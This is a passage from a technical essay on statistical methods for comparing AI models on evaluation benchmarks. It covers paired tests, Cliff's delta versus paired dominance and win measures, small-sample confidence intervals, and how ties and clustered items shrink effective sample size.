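| Test | Continuous: false alarms | Power | Ratings: false alarms | Power | Right or wrong: false alarms | Power |
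|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | 4.8 | 53.7 | 4.1 | 47.2 | 2.7 | 35.4 |
| Paired t-test | 4.9 | 54.2 | 4.7 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 36.9 |
| Permutation | 4.8 | 54.1 | 2.7 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Sign test | 3.2 | 43.9 | 2.5 | 40.8 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 6.6 | 58.1 | 5.7 | 51.5 | 2.9 | 37.0 |

On continuous scores, the t-test, the permutation test and the Wilcoxon test are nearly indistinguishable. The sign test detects fewer differences because it doesn't use their size. On the real continuous scores, the t-test detected 72.9% of differences, the permutation test 72.4%, the Wilcoxon test 69.6% and the sign test 63.5%. The ordinary bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the items with replacement, has the highest power, but it gives too many false alarms on continuous scores and ratings.

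In the worst single setting, the Wilcoxon test and the t-test each gave false alarms in 9.7% of runs on continuous scores. With only 300 runs per setting, though, even a perfect test would probably reach about 9% in the worst of several hundred settings.

The permutation test is much stricter on ratings than on continuous scores because many random sign flips of coarse scores give exactly the observed average. This is also why the exact p-value in the notes is 0.064 and the approximate one is 0.051. With right-or-wrong scores, the permutation test is the same as the exact sign test, so the two rows agree.

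Arawjo chose the Wilcoxon test for continuous scores and ratings because it is slightly more cautious in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions and is already familiar in many fields. The sign test is the more conservative alternative. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test, which had 1.9% false alarms and 33.2% power. The Wilcoxon test did slightly better there, which Arawjo found odd. But if the analyst drops the zero differences, all the remaining differences have the same size and rank, and the Wilcoxon test becomes the ordinary asymptotic McNemar test. That test is less strict than the mid-p version, so one would expect it to have higher power.

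These results don't settle which test is best for zero-inflated scores. One of the 14 continuous shapes is fairly similar to the notes, with 70% zeros and the rest spread around an average of about a third. But Arawjo pools it with the other 13 shapes, so its error rate and power don't appear separately. The appendix also doesn't state how the Wilcoxon test treated zeros, although that decision changes the p-value on the notes from 0.077 to 0.014. The simulation code is public, so anyone planning a test with many zeros could run that shape alone under both methods.

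The real-data check also favors the signed-rank test because it could not include two models with equal averages and lopsided differences, a case where the test can go wrong. The check randomly swaps two models' scores, which makes the differences symmetric. The t-test had nearly the same false-alarm rate as the signed-rank test and slightly more power on every type of score. For an evaluator who cares about the item average and has many ties, these figures support the t-test at least as well as the test Arawjo recommends.

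These tests assume that the scores are fair to both models. Arawjo also simulated scores from AI judges with various biases and found that standard tests on those scores often reported differences that did not exist. For several measures of agreement on the 1-to-5 ratings, the risk of such false positives was highest when the judge agreed closely with human raters, at 0.80 to 0.90. A judge with little random error but a small preference for one model's style gives that model a consistent advantage, which any of the tests above may find significant.

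## Stating how large the difference is: Cliff's delta and its paired alternatives

The p-values for the 200 notes run from 0.014 to 0.077, but measuring how much better B is requires an *effect size*. The simplest is B's lead in average score, 0.0475, or one more fact in every ten or eleven notes. Many researchers prefer an effect size without units, so that readers can compare results from tests with different scales. One popular choice is Cliff's delta, which is 0.063 for the notes, a value that common software labels "negligible". Yet B wins more than twice as many notes as it loses, and this ratio of wins to losses is also an effect size.

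### Every score of B against every score of A

Cliff's delta ignores which note a score came from. The analyst compares each of B's scores with each of A's, counts how often B's is higher and how often A's is higher, and divides the difference by the number of comparisons:

δ = (#(bᵢ > aⱼ) − #(bᵢ < aⱼ)) / n², over all i and j.

In an example from *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, Meissel and Yao (2024) compare six earlier scores (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4) with five later ones (2, 3, 3, 4, 4). The later score is higher in 17 of the 30 possible pairs and lower in 5, so delta is (17 − 5) / 30 = 0.40.

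The 200 notes give 200 × 200 = 40,000 cross-pairs:

- B higher: 36 × 136 + 41 × 136 + 41 × 29 = 11,661
- A higher: 29 × 123 + 35 × 123 + 35 × 36 = 9,132
- equal: the other 19,207.

Delta is therefore (11,661 − 9,132) / 40,000 = 0.063. In a random draw of one score from each model, B's score will be higher than A's 29% of the time, lower 23% of the time, and equal 48% of the time.

The sign depends on the order of subtraction, which differs between software packages. The R function in *Dominance Effect Sizes for Rank Based Differences* returns +1 when the first list of scores completely dominates, while the one in *Ordinal Dominance Statistics* returns +1 when the second does.

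### Where "negligible" comes from

R Documentation's *Cliff's Delta effect size for ordinal variables* describes a widely used function that prints a verbal label next to delta. The label is "negligible" below 0.147, "small" below 0.33, "medium" below 0.474 and "large" otherwise. The documentation cites a 2006 conference paper by Romano, Kromrey, Coraggio and Skowronek as the source of these cut-offs. That paper examined whether analysts should use t-tests and Cohen's d to compare groups on the NSSE, a survey of American college students, and on similar surveys.

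The cut-offs for delta are based on Jacob Cohen's work. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's tables show that when two normal curves are that far apart, 14.7%, 33.0% and 47.4% of their combined area does not overlap. These percentages were used as the cut-offs for delta on the reasoning that delta also measures non-overlap.

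That reasoning is wrong, or at best approximate. Suppose A scores 0.5 on every note, while B scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest. The two sets have no score in common, but B's score is higher in half of the cross-pairs and lower in the other half, so delta is 0. The two quantities differ even for normal curves. *Ordinal Dominance Statistics* gives the chance that a random score from one normal curve exceeds a random score from another. For curves of equal width, this chance is Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and delta is twice the chance minus 1.

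| Cohen's label | d | Non-overlap, used as the cut-off | Delta for the same two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.428 |

The usual cut-offs are therefore stricter than the d benchmarks they are meant to match. This mismatch also distorts conversions back to d. Meissel and Yao compare teachers' ratings of pupils in two schools and find a delta of 0.12, which they convert to a d of 0.16. The raw data give a d of 0.31, and they attribute the gap to bias in the raw d when data are non-normal. The normal-curve formula would convert 0.12 to about 0.21, so roughly a third of the gap comes from their conversion.

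For the notes, delta is also below 0.112, so correcting the cut-offs wouldn't change the label. The more serious problem is that nobody derived either set of cut-offs from how much a difference between two AI models matters. When every score is 0 or 1, delta equals the difference in accuracy, because P(B right)·P(A wrong) − P(A right)·P(B wrong) simplifies to P(B right) − P(A right). Raising accuracy from 60% to 74% therefore gives a delta of 0.14, which is labelled "negligible" even though most developers would be very pleased with that gain. Meissel and Yao themselves call the labels conventional rules of thumb and advise readers to judge an effect against earlier research in the same field.

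### Reading a published delta

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) use Cliff's delta in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*. They asked seven language models to write Python classes, which are self-contained units of code, and scored each class by the share of automatic tests it passed. One set of 100 classes was written by hand for an earlier benchmark. Two more sets of 200 came from real software projects, one from before the models' training data ended and one from after.

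From the hand-made classes to the real ones, the average pass rate fell by 44 to 61 percentage points, and Cliff's delta was 0.46 to 0.64. The two ranges are nearly the same, as they would be if most classes passed either all of their tests or none, so a reader can take these deltas as roughly the drop in the pass rate.

Only one of the seven models, GPT-OSS, differed significantly between the older and newer real classes, with an adjusted p-value of 0.019 and a delta of −0.125, which is labeled "negligible". A difference can be both significant and "negligible", but the label doesn't show that it is too small to matter. Across the seven models, the differences in average pass rate between these two sets ran from −9.05 to +4.57 points, and all were labeled "negligible", though nine points would be a large lead on a leaderboard. The label matters little in this study, because the negative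 sign means GPT-OSS did *better* on the newer classes, the opposite of what memorizing the older ones would produce. Rahman and colleagues also report the mean differences with confidence intervals, because delta doesn't quantify the actual difference, and those are the figures to read first.

Cliff's delta is a natural choice there because the sets contain different classes, so their items can't be paired. When two models are run on the same notes, their results are paired by note, and delta does not preserve that pairing.

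### What delta loses when the items are paired

Suppose A scores 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 on 100 items, and B scores exactly 0.01 more on each. B wins every item, but its score is higher in only 5,050 of the 10,000 cross-pairs and lower in 4,851, so delta is about 0.02. Delta is this small because scores vary much more between items than between the two models.

The notes show a milder case of the same problem. Delta depends only on the table's row and column totals, so it is also 0.063 for the earlier table with the same totals but 19 wins for B and no losses.

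Zeros create a second difficulty. In 136 × 123 = 16,728 of the cross-pairs, or 42%, both scores are zero. These pairs can't favor either model, so delta can't exceed 0.58. The true ceiling is much lower, because each of A's 64 non-zero scores also beats each of B's 123 zeros. Even if all of B's non-zero scores were higher than all of A's, delta would be only

(77 × 200 − 64 × 123) / 40,000 = 0.19.

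With this many zeros, B's advantage could not have counted as "medium", however well B did on the notes where it found something. If both models score zero on the same share q of the items, delta can be at most (1 − q)². This maximum falls below 0.147 once q passes 62%, so any difference between the models is then labelled "negligible". If two models each score zero on 90% of the items in a hard benchmark, delta can't exceed 0.01.

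A measure can shrink as zeros accumulate and still be correct. If both models scored zero on 800 more notes, delta would fall from 0.063 to 0.013, but B's average lead would also fall, from 0.0475 to 0.0095, and a user who has to process all 1,000 notes would gain less per note from choosing B. The mistake is to judge the smaller delta by cut-offs that assume two normal distributions.

### The case for delta on paired data

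Meissel and Yao, who consider a class of pupils tested twice, defend using the ordinary delta even when the data are paired. They argue, following Dunlap and colleagues (1996), that matching makes an estimate more reliable but is generally no reason to change its size. Effect sizes based on changes within individuals tend to be larger, and researchers often don't state which kind they used, so a review that combines both kinds can reach badly wrong conclusions. For most questions about a whole group, they recommend comparing the two overall distributions, and they give the within-person version in a footnote for those who need it.

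This is a reasonable position when the question is about the overall distributions. For example, if one office uses A and another uses B, each on its own notes, delta shows which office will more often have the better result when we compare a random note from each. Delta also suits a study that must compare its results with those of studies in which the models saw different items.

Someone choosing a model for a given set of notes has a different question, because either model would process the same notes. They want to know on how many notes B would do better, which delta doesn't measure. The argument about reliability and size also supports the mean difference more than it supports delta, since pairing makes the estimate of B's average lead more precise without changing it.

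### Paired dominance

The direct paired counterpart is *paired dominance*, the share of items B wins minus the share it loses:

(W − L) / n = (34 − 16) / 200 = 0.09.

*Dominance statistic for two-sample paired data* (Mangiafico) describes the dominance statistic as an effect size for the paired sign test. In the example where B is 0.01 better on every item, it equals 1. Its maximum can also be below 1, but is higher than delta's. Given the zeros in the notes, it could have reached 77 / 200 = 0.385. For two models that each fail 90% of the items, its maximum is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for delta.

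Cliff had already defined this measure. *Ordinal Dominance Statistics* explains that for paired data Cliff split the comparisons into two groups. The *within* delta uses only the n comparisons in which both scores come from the same item, and is the same as paired dominance. The *between* delta uses the other n(n − 1). For the notes, the within delta is 0.09 and the between delta is (2,529 − 18) / 39,800 = 0.063. The software also reports their sum, 0.153, as a *combined* figure. This figure can range from −2 to 2, so the usual cut-offs don't apply to it, and using them on the notes would wrongly change "negligible" to "small". In a paper, "Cliff's delta for paired data" could refer to any of the three.

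Clinical trial statisticians use *net benefit* to mean the chance of a better outcome minus the chance of a worse one. Trials usually have no natural pairs, so statisticians compare every treated patient with every control patient, which for a single outcome gives Cliff's delta. If the patients are matched, net benefit is paired dominance instead, so an evaluator who borrows the term should specify the pairs. *Ordinal Dominance Statistics* also gives a clinical interpretation, the *number needed to treat*, which is 1 divided by delta. For paired dominance this is 1 / 0.09 ≈ 11, so for every 11 notes given to B instead of A, B's wins exceed its losses by about one.

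Paired dominance is also used to compare AI models under another name, the *win difference*. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from three general-purpose models and OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool. Their main measure, fixed in advance, was the win difference, (wins − losses) / N, with ties allowed. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win difference against the other three combined was 24.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 30.8).

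The separate win rates are more informative than that single figure. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, and the physicians saw no difference in the remaining 40%. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini won 28.5% of comparisons, Claude won 26.4%, and 45% were ties. The main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, which may favor it. On questions from a public benchmark, its win difference for accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points. Win differences also depend on the judge. When Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same comparisons, the win differences were more extreme than those from the physicians.

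### Seven sizes for one difference

If the analyst drops the 150 ties, paired dominance among the remaining 50 notes is 18 / 50 = 0.36. The *win ratio*, W / L, also ignores ties and is 34 / 16 = 2.1. The *win odds* counts half the ties as wins and half as losses, which gives (34 + 75) / (16 + 75) = 1.20.

The *matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation* goes with the signed-rank test. It is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total, (812 − 463) / 1,275 = 0.27. This is lower than 0.36 because the large gaps, which have the high ranks, favor B by only 8 to 7. Like the test, the correlation depends on how zero differences are handled. With Pratt's ranks, the same formula gives 3,049 / 8,775 = 0.35, or 0.15 if the denominator also includes the ranks of the ties.

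*Dominance Effect Sizes for Rank Based Differences* describes a function for this correlation that treats the two lists as unpaired unless the analyst sets an option. The unpaired version is Cliff's delta. An analyst who forgets the option gets 0.063 instead of 0.27, reported under the same name.

| Effect size | Calculation | Value | 95% interval | What the 150 tied notes do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
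| Mean difference | 9.5 / 200 | 0.0475 | −0.0002 to 0.095 | Each counts as a difference of zero |
| Cliff's delta | 2,529 / 40,000 | 0.063 | 0.003 to 0.12 | Nothing as ties, since delta ignores the pairs |
| Paired dominance | 18 / 200 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | Pull it toward 0 |
| Dominance, non-tied notes | 18 / 50 | 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.58 | Drop out |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 349 / 1,275 | 0.27 | −0.02 to 0.53 | Drop out |
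| Win ratio | 34 / 16 | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.8 | Drop out |
| Win odds | 109 / 91 | 1.20 | 1.04 to 1.38 | Pull it toward 1 |

An author could make B look good by reporting that it wins twice as often as A, or play down its advantage by reporting a negligible delta, and both figures would be correct. Measures that drop ties describe only the notes on which the models differ, while the others describe all the notes, so readers need to know which kind of measure they are given.

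For the same table, the cut-offs for delta would label paired dominance "negligible" at 0.09, the rank-biserial correlation "small" at 0.27, and dominance among the non-tied notes "medium" at 0.36. The R package that computes the rank-biserial correlation also offers labels that Funder and Ozer proposed in 2019 for correlations in psychology, and these make 0.27 "medium". Neither scale adjusts for the share of ties, although ties cause the difference between 0.09 and 0.36.

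Splitting ties can also mislead when the result is put into words. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, recommend a measure called A, which they consider easier to understand than Cohen's d. For paired scores, A is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. One of their examples compares the promises that 83 people in relationships made with the promises they kept. A is 0.66, which Ruscio and Gera read as a 66% chance that a randomly chosen person kept fewer promises than they had made. But nobody can keep more promises than they made, so everyone who did not fall short was a tie. If w is the share who fell short, then w + (1 − w) / 2 = 0.66 and w = 0.32, so only about a third of the people broke a promise.

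For the notes, the statistic A is (34 + 75) / 200 = 0.545. Someone could easily misreport this as "model B beats model A on 54.5% of notes", when B does so on 17%. Mangiafico gives the conversion A = dominance / 2 + 0.5, so the statistic carries the same information as paired dominance but is easier to misreport.

The mean difference avoids these problems when the scores have a meaningful unit. Readers can understand "B finds 19 more facts in 200 notes" without a label, and a user who knows what a missing fact costs can work out whether the lead is worth paying for. Paired dominance is more useful when the scores are only ratings or preferences.

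### Intervals for the notes

A single value leaves out how much the effect size could vary with another set of notes. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would contain the true value 95% of the time. The paired t interval for the mean difference is

0.0475 ± 1.972 × 0.0242 = −0.0002 to 0.095,

where 1.972 comes from the t distribution with 199 degrees of freedom. The interval just includes zero, which matches the t-test's p-value of 0.051, but it is more useful than the p-value. It shows that the data fit anything from no lead at all to twice the observed one. A user for whom a lead of 0.02 would justify switching to B can't yet tell whether B has it.

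For paired dominance, each note contributes +1, 0 or −1, and the standard error follows from the spread of those values:

√(Σ(dᵢ − D)² / (n(n − 1))) = √(48.38 / 39,800) = 0.035,

which gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.16. *Ordinal Dominance Statistics* warns that Cliff's own book and some later works print this formula with n − 1 in the denominator instead of n(n − 1). On the notes, the misprint would make the standard error 0.49 and the interval almost as wide as the whole possible range of the measure. (The interval for the win odds in the table comes from converting the two ends of the interval for paired dominance.)

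For the non-tied notes, B's share of wins is p = 34 / 50 = 0.68. The *Wilson interval* for a share based on d items is

(p + z²/2d ± z√(p(1 − p)/d + z²/4d²)) / (1 + z²/d), with z = 1.96.

The interval for p here runs from 0.54 to 0.79. Dominance among the non-tied notes is 2p − 1, so its interval runs from 0.08 to 0.58. The win ratio is p / (1 − p), so its interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8. The interval for the rank-biserial correlation uses Fisher's transformation, as the R package does, with the signed-rank test's standard deviation of 197.7.

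The interval for the ordinary Cliff's delta should also account for pairing. Treating the two lists of scores as unrelated gives an interval of −0.03 to 0.16. Accounting for the fact that both lists came from the same notes narrows it to about 0.003 to 0.12. The function that R Documentation describes has no option for paired data, so it gives the wider interval.

### Intervals with fewer than 100 items

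With 200 notes, 50 of them non-tied, different methods give similar intervals. On small test sets, some methods become unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for a single model with right-or-wrong answers. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors".) They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 data sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the CLT-based 95% interval had coverage of only 92.5%.

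The failure is most obvious when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The ordinary bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling identical scores can only produce the same scores. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally plausible, then updates this with the data. After s right answers and f wrong ones, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 34 wins in 50 non-tied notes, this gives 0.54 to 0.79, the same as the Wilson interval to two decimal places.

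The problem is worse for paired differences, because two models can tie on every item of a small sample even when their true success rates differ. Suppose A alone succeeds on 8% of items and B never succeeds alone. In a sample of 15 items, every item will be a tie 29% of the time, since 0.92¹⁵ = 0.29. When that happens, the bootstrap interval is 0 to 0, which excludes the true difference of 8 percentage points.

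Arawjo measured the coverage of paired intervals in the same simulations that compared the tests. The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true difference. The last column gives the worst result in any single setting.

| Scores and method | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 100 | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong: ordinary bootstrap | 62.9 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 1.0 |
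| Right or wrong: BCa bootstrap | 55.1 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 85.6 | 1.0 |
| Right or wrong: Bayesian paired | 98.6 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 89.0 |
| Right or wrong: Bonett–Price | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 91.7 |
| Continuous: ordinary bootstrap | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 82.3 |
| Continuous: smooth bootstrap | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 87.0 |
| Continuous: paired t | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 86.7 |
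| Continuous: logit-t | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 86.7 |

For A, Ruscio and Gera recommend the BCa bootstrap, which adjusts for bias and skewness, but it did worst of the methods in the table on right-or-wrong scores. This result applies to their advice because, with such scores, the difference in accuracy equals paired dominance, and A is that value rescaled. Mangiafico's function also uses a bootstrap, and according to its documentation, the interval may be unreliable in small samples or when dominance is close to 1 or −1.

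These averages make the bootstrap look worse than it would in most real comparisons, because Arawjo deliberately included many lopsided cases in which almost all the wins go to one model. On samples from real benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true difference 83% of the time with 15 items, 91% with 30 and 95.5% with 100. The ordinary bootstrap is still a poor choice below 50 items, and Arawjo advises against nearly all bootstrap intervals below 100. The smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score, is the exception for continuous scores, but its intervals stay slightly too wide as the sample grows.

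The Bonett–Price interval avoids the collapse by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. With w = (W + 1) / (n + 2) and l = (L + 1) / (n + 2), it is

(w − l) ± 1.96 √((w + l − (w − l)²) / (n + 2)).

For 20 items that are all ties, the formula gives an interval from −0.13 to 0.13, whereas the bootstrap would give 0 to 0. The formula needs only the numbers of wins, losses and items, so it also works for paired dominance when scores have more than two values. On the 200 notes it gives 0.02 to 0.16, as before.

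Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price to the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues because it has better worst-case coverage, gives fewer false alarms and runs much faster. The advantage in accuracy is slight. Worst-case coverage was 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian method, a difference of 8 runs out of 300. The false-alarm rates, 1.2% and 2.3%, were both far below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method detected somewhat more real differences, 24.4% against 20.4%. On real benchmark data, the two methods were nearly equal on a score that combines the width of an interval with how far it misses. A stronger reason to prefer Bonett–Price is that evaluators would like to use one method for any number of items, and according to Arawjo the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125.

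For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends the logit-t interval, which applies the t formula on a stretched scale to keep the result within the possible range. The ordinary paired t interval did almost as well. Coverage for both fell to 86.7% in their worst setting, which is too low for chance to explain with 300 runs, so neither is reliable for every shape of data.

A demonstration in the same paper shows that reliable intervals can require more test items to detect a difference. Arawjo wrote eight prompts that asked a small model to sort customer-support tickets, ran them on 120 tickets, and repeatedly drew 20 of these as if they were the whole test. The ordinary bootstrap's intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true value in 88% of draws, and the BCa bootstrap's in 82%. Bonett–Price intervals, widened to allow for all 28 comparisons between prompts, almost always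 contained the true value. But they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

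## How much evidence the items hold: ties, related items and repeated runs

Arawjo could almost always rule out the worst prompt with 80 support tickets, but almost never with 20. More items usually provide more evidence, but the number of items can be a poor guide to how much. A data set's *effective sample size* for a given analysis is the number of independent, informative observations that would provide the same amount of evidence. For the 200 notes, it can be well below 200 because most of the notes are ties and several may come from the same source. The models' answers also vary by chance from run to run, and repeated runs can reduce this noise.

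### Ties and the power of the sign test

The sign test uses only the 50 non-tied notes. With d non-tied items, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 2ᵈ, reached when one model wins them all. That is 0.0625 for five items and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six non-tied items, the test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if the test set has 10,000 items.

Evaluators usually aim for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. Suppose B would win a share p of all non-tied items in the population. In a sample of d of them, B's share of wins has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/d). The result is significant at the 5% level if the share is above 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√d. For this to happen 80% of the time, the threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations below p:

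0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√d = p − 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)/d).

Solving for d gives

d = ((0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

If B wins 60% of the non-tied items, the evaluator needs (1.392 / 0.1)² ≈ 194 non-tied items. When 75% of items tie, that requires 194 / 0.25, or about 775 items in total.

| B's share of wins among non-tied items | Non-tied items needed | Total items needed if 75% tie |
|---|---|---|
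| 55% | 783 | 3,130 |
| 60% | 194 | 775 |
| 70% | 47 | 187 |
| 80% | 20 | 77 |

The formula uses a normal approximation. With 194 non-tied items and a true share of 60%, the exact test would detect the difference about 76% of the time and the mid-p test about 81%.

With only 50 non-tied notes and the same true share, the exact test would detect B's advantage 24% of the time. B would need at least 33 wins (66%) to reach significance, so every significant result in its favor would exaggerate its advantage.

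An evaluator can estimate the share of ties from a small pilot. If nearly everything ties because the items are too hard, replacing the impossible ones makes the test more sensitive, but the average score then describes an easier population of items.

Ties do matter for estimating the average difference. With 800 more tied notes, as in the earlier example, B's lead would be only 0.0095. The t-test's p-value would still be 0.051, because the standard error would shrink almost in proportion to the lead, from 0.024 to 0.0049. But the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.019 instead of 0 to 0.095, so a user who needs a lead of at least 0.02 to justify switching could decide against B.

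### Planning for a difference in averages

For the item average, Miller gives the required number of independent items as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance across items of the real difference between the models. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to chance in each model's answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item. With one run each, the bracket is the variance of the paired differences, which is 0.117 for the notes.

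Detecting a lead of 0.0475 with 80% probability therefore requires 7.85 × 0.117 / 0.0475², or about 407 notes. Detecting a lead of 0.03 with the same probability requires about 1,020. With 200 notes, the smallest lead the test would detect 80% of the time is 0.068, which is larger than B's lead.

Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 969 questions when the variance is 1/9, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. (The 1/9 comes from the apparent slip mentioned earlier. With 1/12, the answer is about 727.) The suggestion is useful as an order of magnitude, but the variance differs between tests, so an evaluator should estimate it from a pilot. Few specialized tests have 1,000 questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, cites the figure of 1,000 and acknowledges that it lacks statistical power.

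Power analysis is one of five recommendations in Miller's paper. The others are to calculate standard errors from the observed scores, to adjust them when questions are related, to reduce the noise in the models' answers, and to analyze paired differences when comparing two models.

### Notes from the same source

Suppose the 200 notes come from 40 clinics, five from each. Notes from one clinic share a layout and vocabulary, so if B handles that layout better, it may gain on several of them. Let r be the correlation between the paired differences on two notes from the same clinic.

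If each difference has variance σ², the sum of m differences from one clinic has a variance made up of m variances σ² and m(m − 1) covariances rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who developed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. The standard error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. When the groups differ in size, using their average size for m gives a reasonable approximation.

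With five notes per clinic and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 notes give about as much evidence as 91 independent ones. The standard error of B's lead rises from 0.024 to 0.036. As a result, t falls from 1.96 to about 1.3, and the p-value rises from 0.05 to about 0.19.

Another 200 notes from the same 40 clinics would raise the effective sample size only from 91 to 108, while 200 from 40 new clinics would raise it to 182. However many notes a clinic supplies, together they can't count as more than 1/r = 3.3 independent notes, so the effective sample size from 40 clinics can't exceed 133.

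In practice, analysts rarely calculate r first. They use a *clustered standard error*, which lets the data show how strongly the items in each group move together. For paired differences dᵢ with average D, Miller's version is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clinics (Σ within the clinic (dᵢ − D))² ).

The analyst adds up the deviations within each clinic before squaring them. If B leads by half a point on two of a clinic's five notes and ties on the rest, the deviations add up to 1 − 5 × 0.0475 = 0.76, which contributes 0.58 to the outer sum. Squaring the five deviations separately would contribute only 0.42. If B wins one note and loses another, the deviations nearly cancel, and the clinic contributes 0.06, compared with 0.51 when they are squared separately. Clustering increases the standard error only if results within a clinic tend to deviate in the same direction.

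Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

Those ratios apply to the score of one model. A paired comparison depends instead on the correlation between the *differences*, which can be much lower. If one clinic's handwriting is terrible, both models will fail on most of its notes. Each model's scores within the clinic will then be strongly correlated, but the differences between the models will mostly be zero. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, makes this distinction. Its 2,400 answers have a correlation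 of 0.258 within each prompt and about 20 answers per prompt, so the design effect is 5.9 and the effective sample size is 407. But every model answered the same prompts, which makes comparisons between models more precise, so applying the design effect to those comparisons would adjust the results in the wrong direction.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, is an extreme case of clustering. It has about 45 questions generated from each maintenance rule, and a model's scores on questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.90. The design effect is about 40, so thousands of questions give only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones, and the interval around a score of 75% widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. The paper concludes that three leading models within a point of each other can't be distinguished.

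Its paired tests are better evidence for this than the wide intervals. When the test treated rules instead of questions as independent, none of the four closest pairs of top models had a p-value below 0.05. Testing by question made the p-values about three times too small. If the standard error of a difference had grown sixfold, as it did for single scores, a p-value of 0.05 would have risen about fifteenfold, to about 0.74. The much smaller threefold change suggests that the differences between models were much less clustered than their scores.

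Some data sets have almost no clustering. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked for it in votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and hardly any prompt appears twice. Adjusting for repeated prompts barely changed the standard errors, as expected from the formula when m is close to 1.

### Facts and tokens as separate trials

Treating the 400 facts in the 200 notes as independent items would overstate the evidence. Suppose that on the 15 notes where each model found one fact, both found the same one. B then found 42 facts that A missed, and A found 23 that B missed. B's lead is still 19 / 400 = 0.0475, but treating the facts as independent reduces its standard error from 0.024 to 0.020 and the p-value from 0.051 to 0.018.

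This happens because each of the 15 notes with a full-point gap now counts as two wins or two losses. Those results are not independent, like the 60 facts in the long note, so the 400 facts here carry only about as much information as 274 independent facts. Using the note as the unit of analysis, or clustering the facts by note, gives the right standard error.

Treating tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, as independent can be much worse, because even a tiny correlation matters when each group is large. If each note required 1,000 tokens of output and the differences on tokens from the same note correlated at 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. A standard error that assumed independence would then be about 3.3 times too small.

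Paraphrases of the same question also form a group of related items. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether further training has made a model's behavior less safe, using 30 questions on each of two topics and six paraphrases of each question, for 180 prompts per topic. Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit and resamples whole questions, so the paraphrases make each question's score less dependent on its exact wording without inflating the sample size.

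### Leaderboard gaps that the items can't resolve

Kotawala applies the formula for required sample size to the gaps shown on public leaderboards. The result, N*, is the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The *resolution ratio* is q = N / N*, where N is the actual number of items. Kotawala calls a pair of models *unresolved* if q is below 1.

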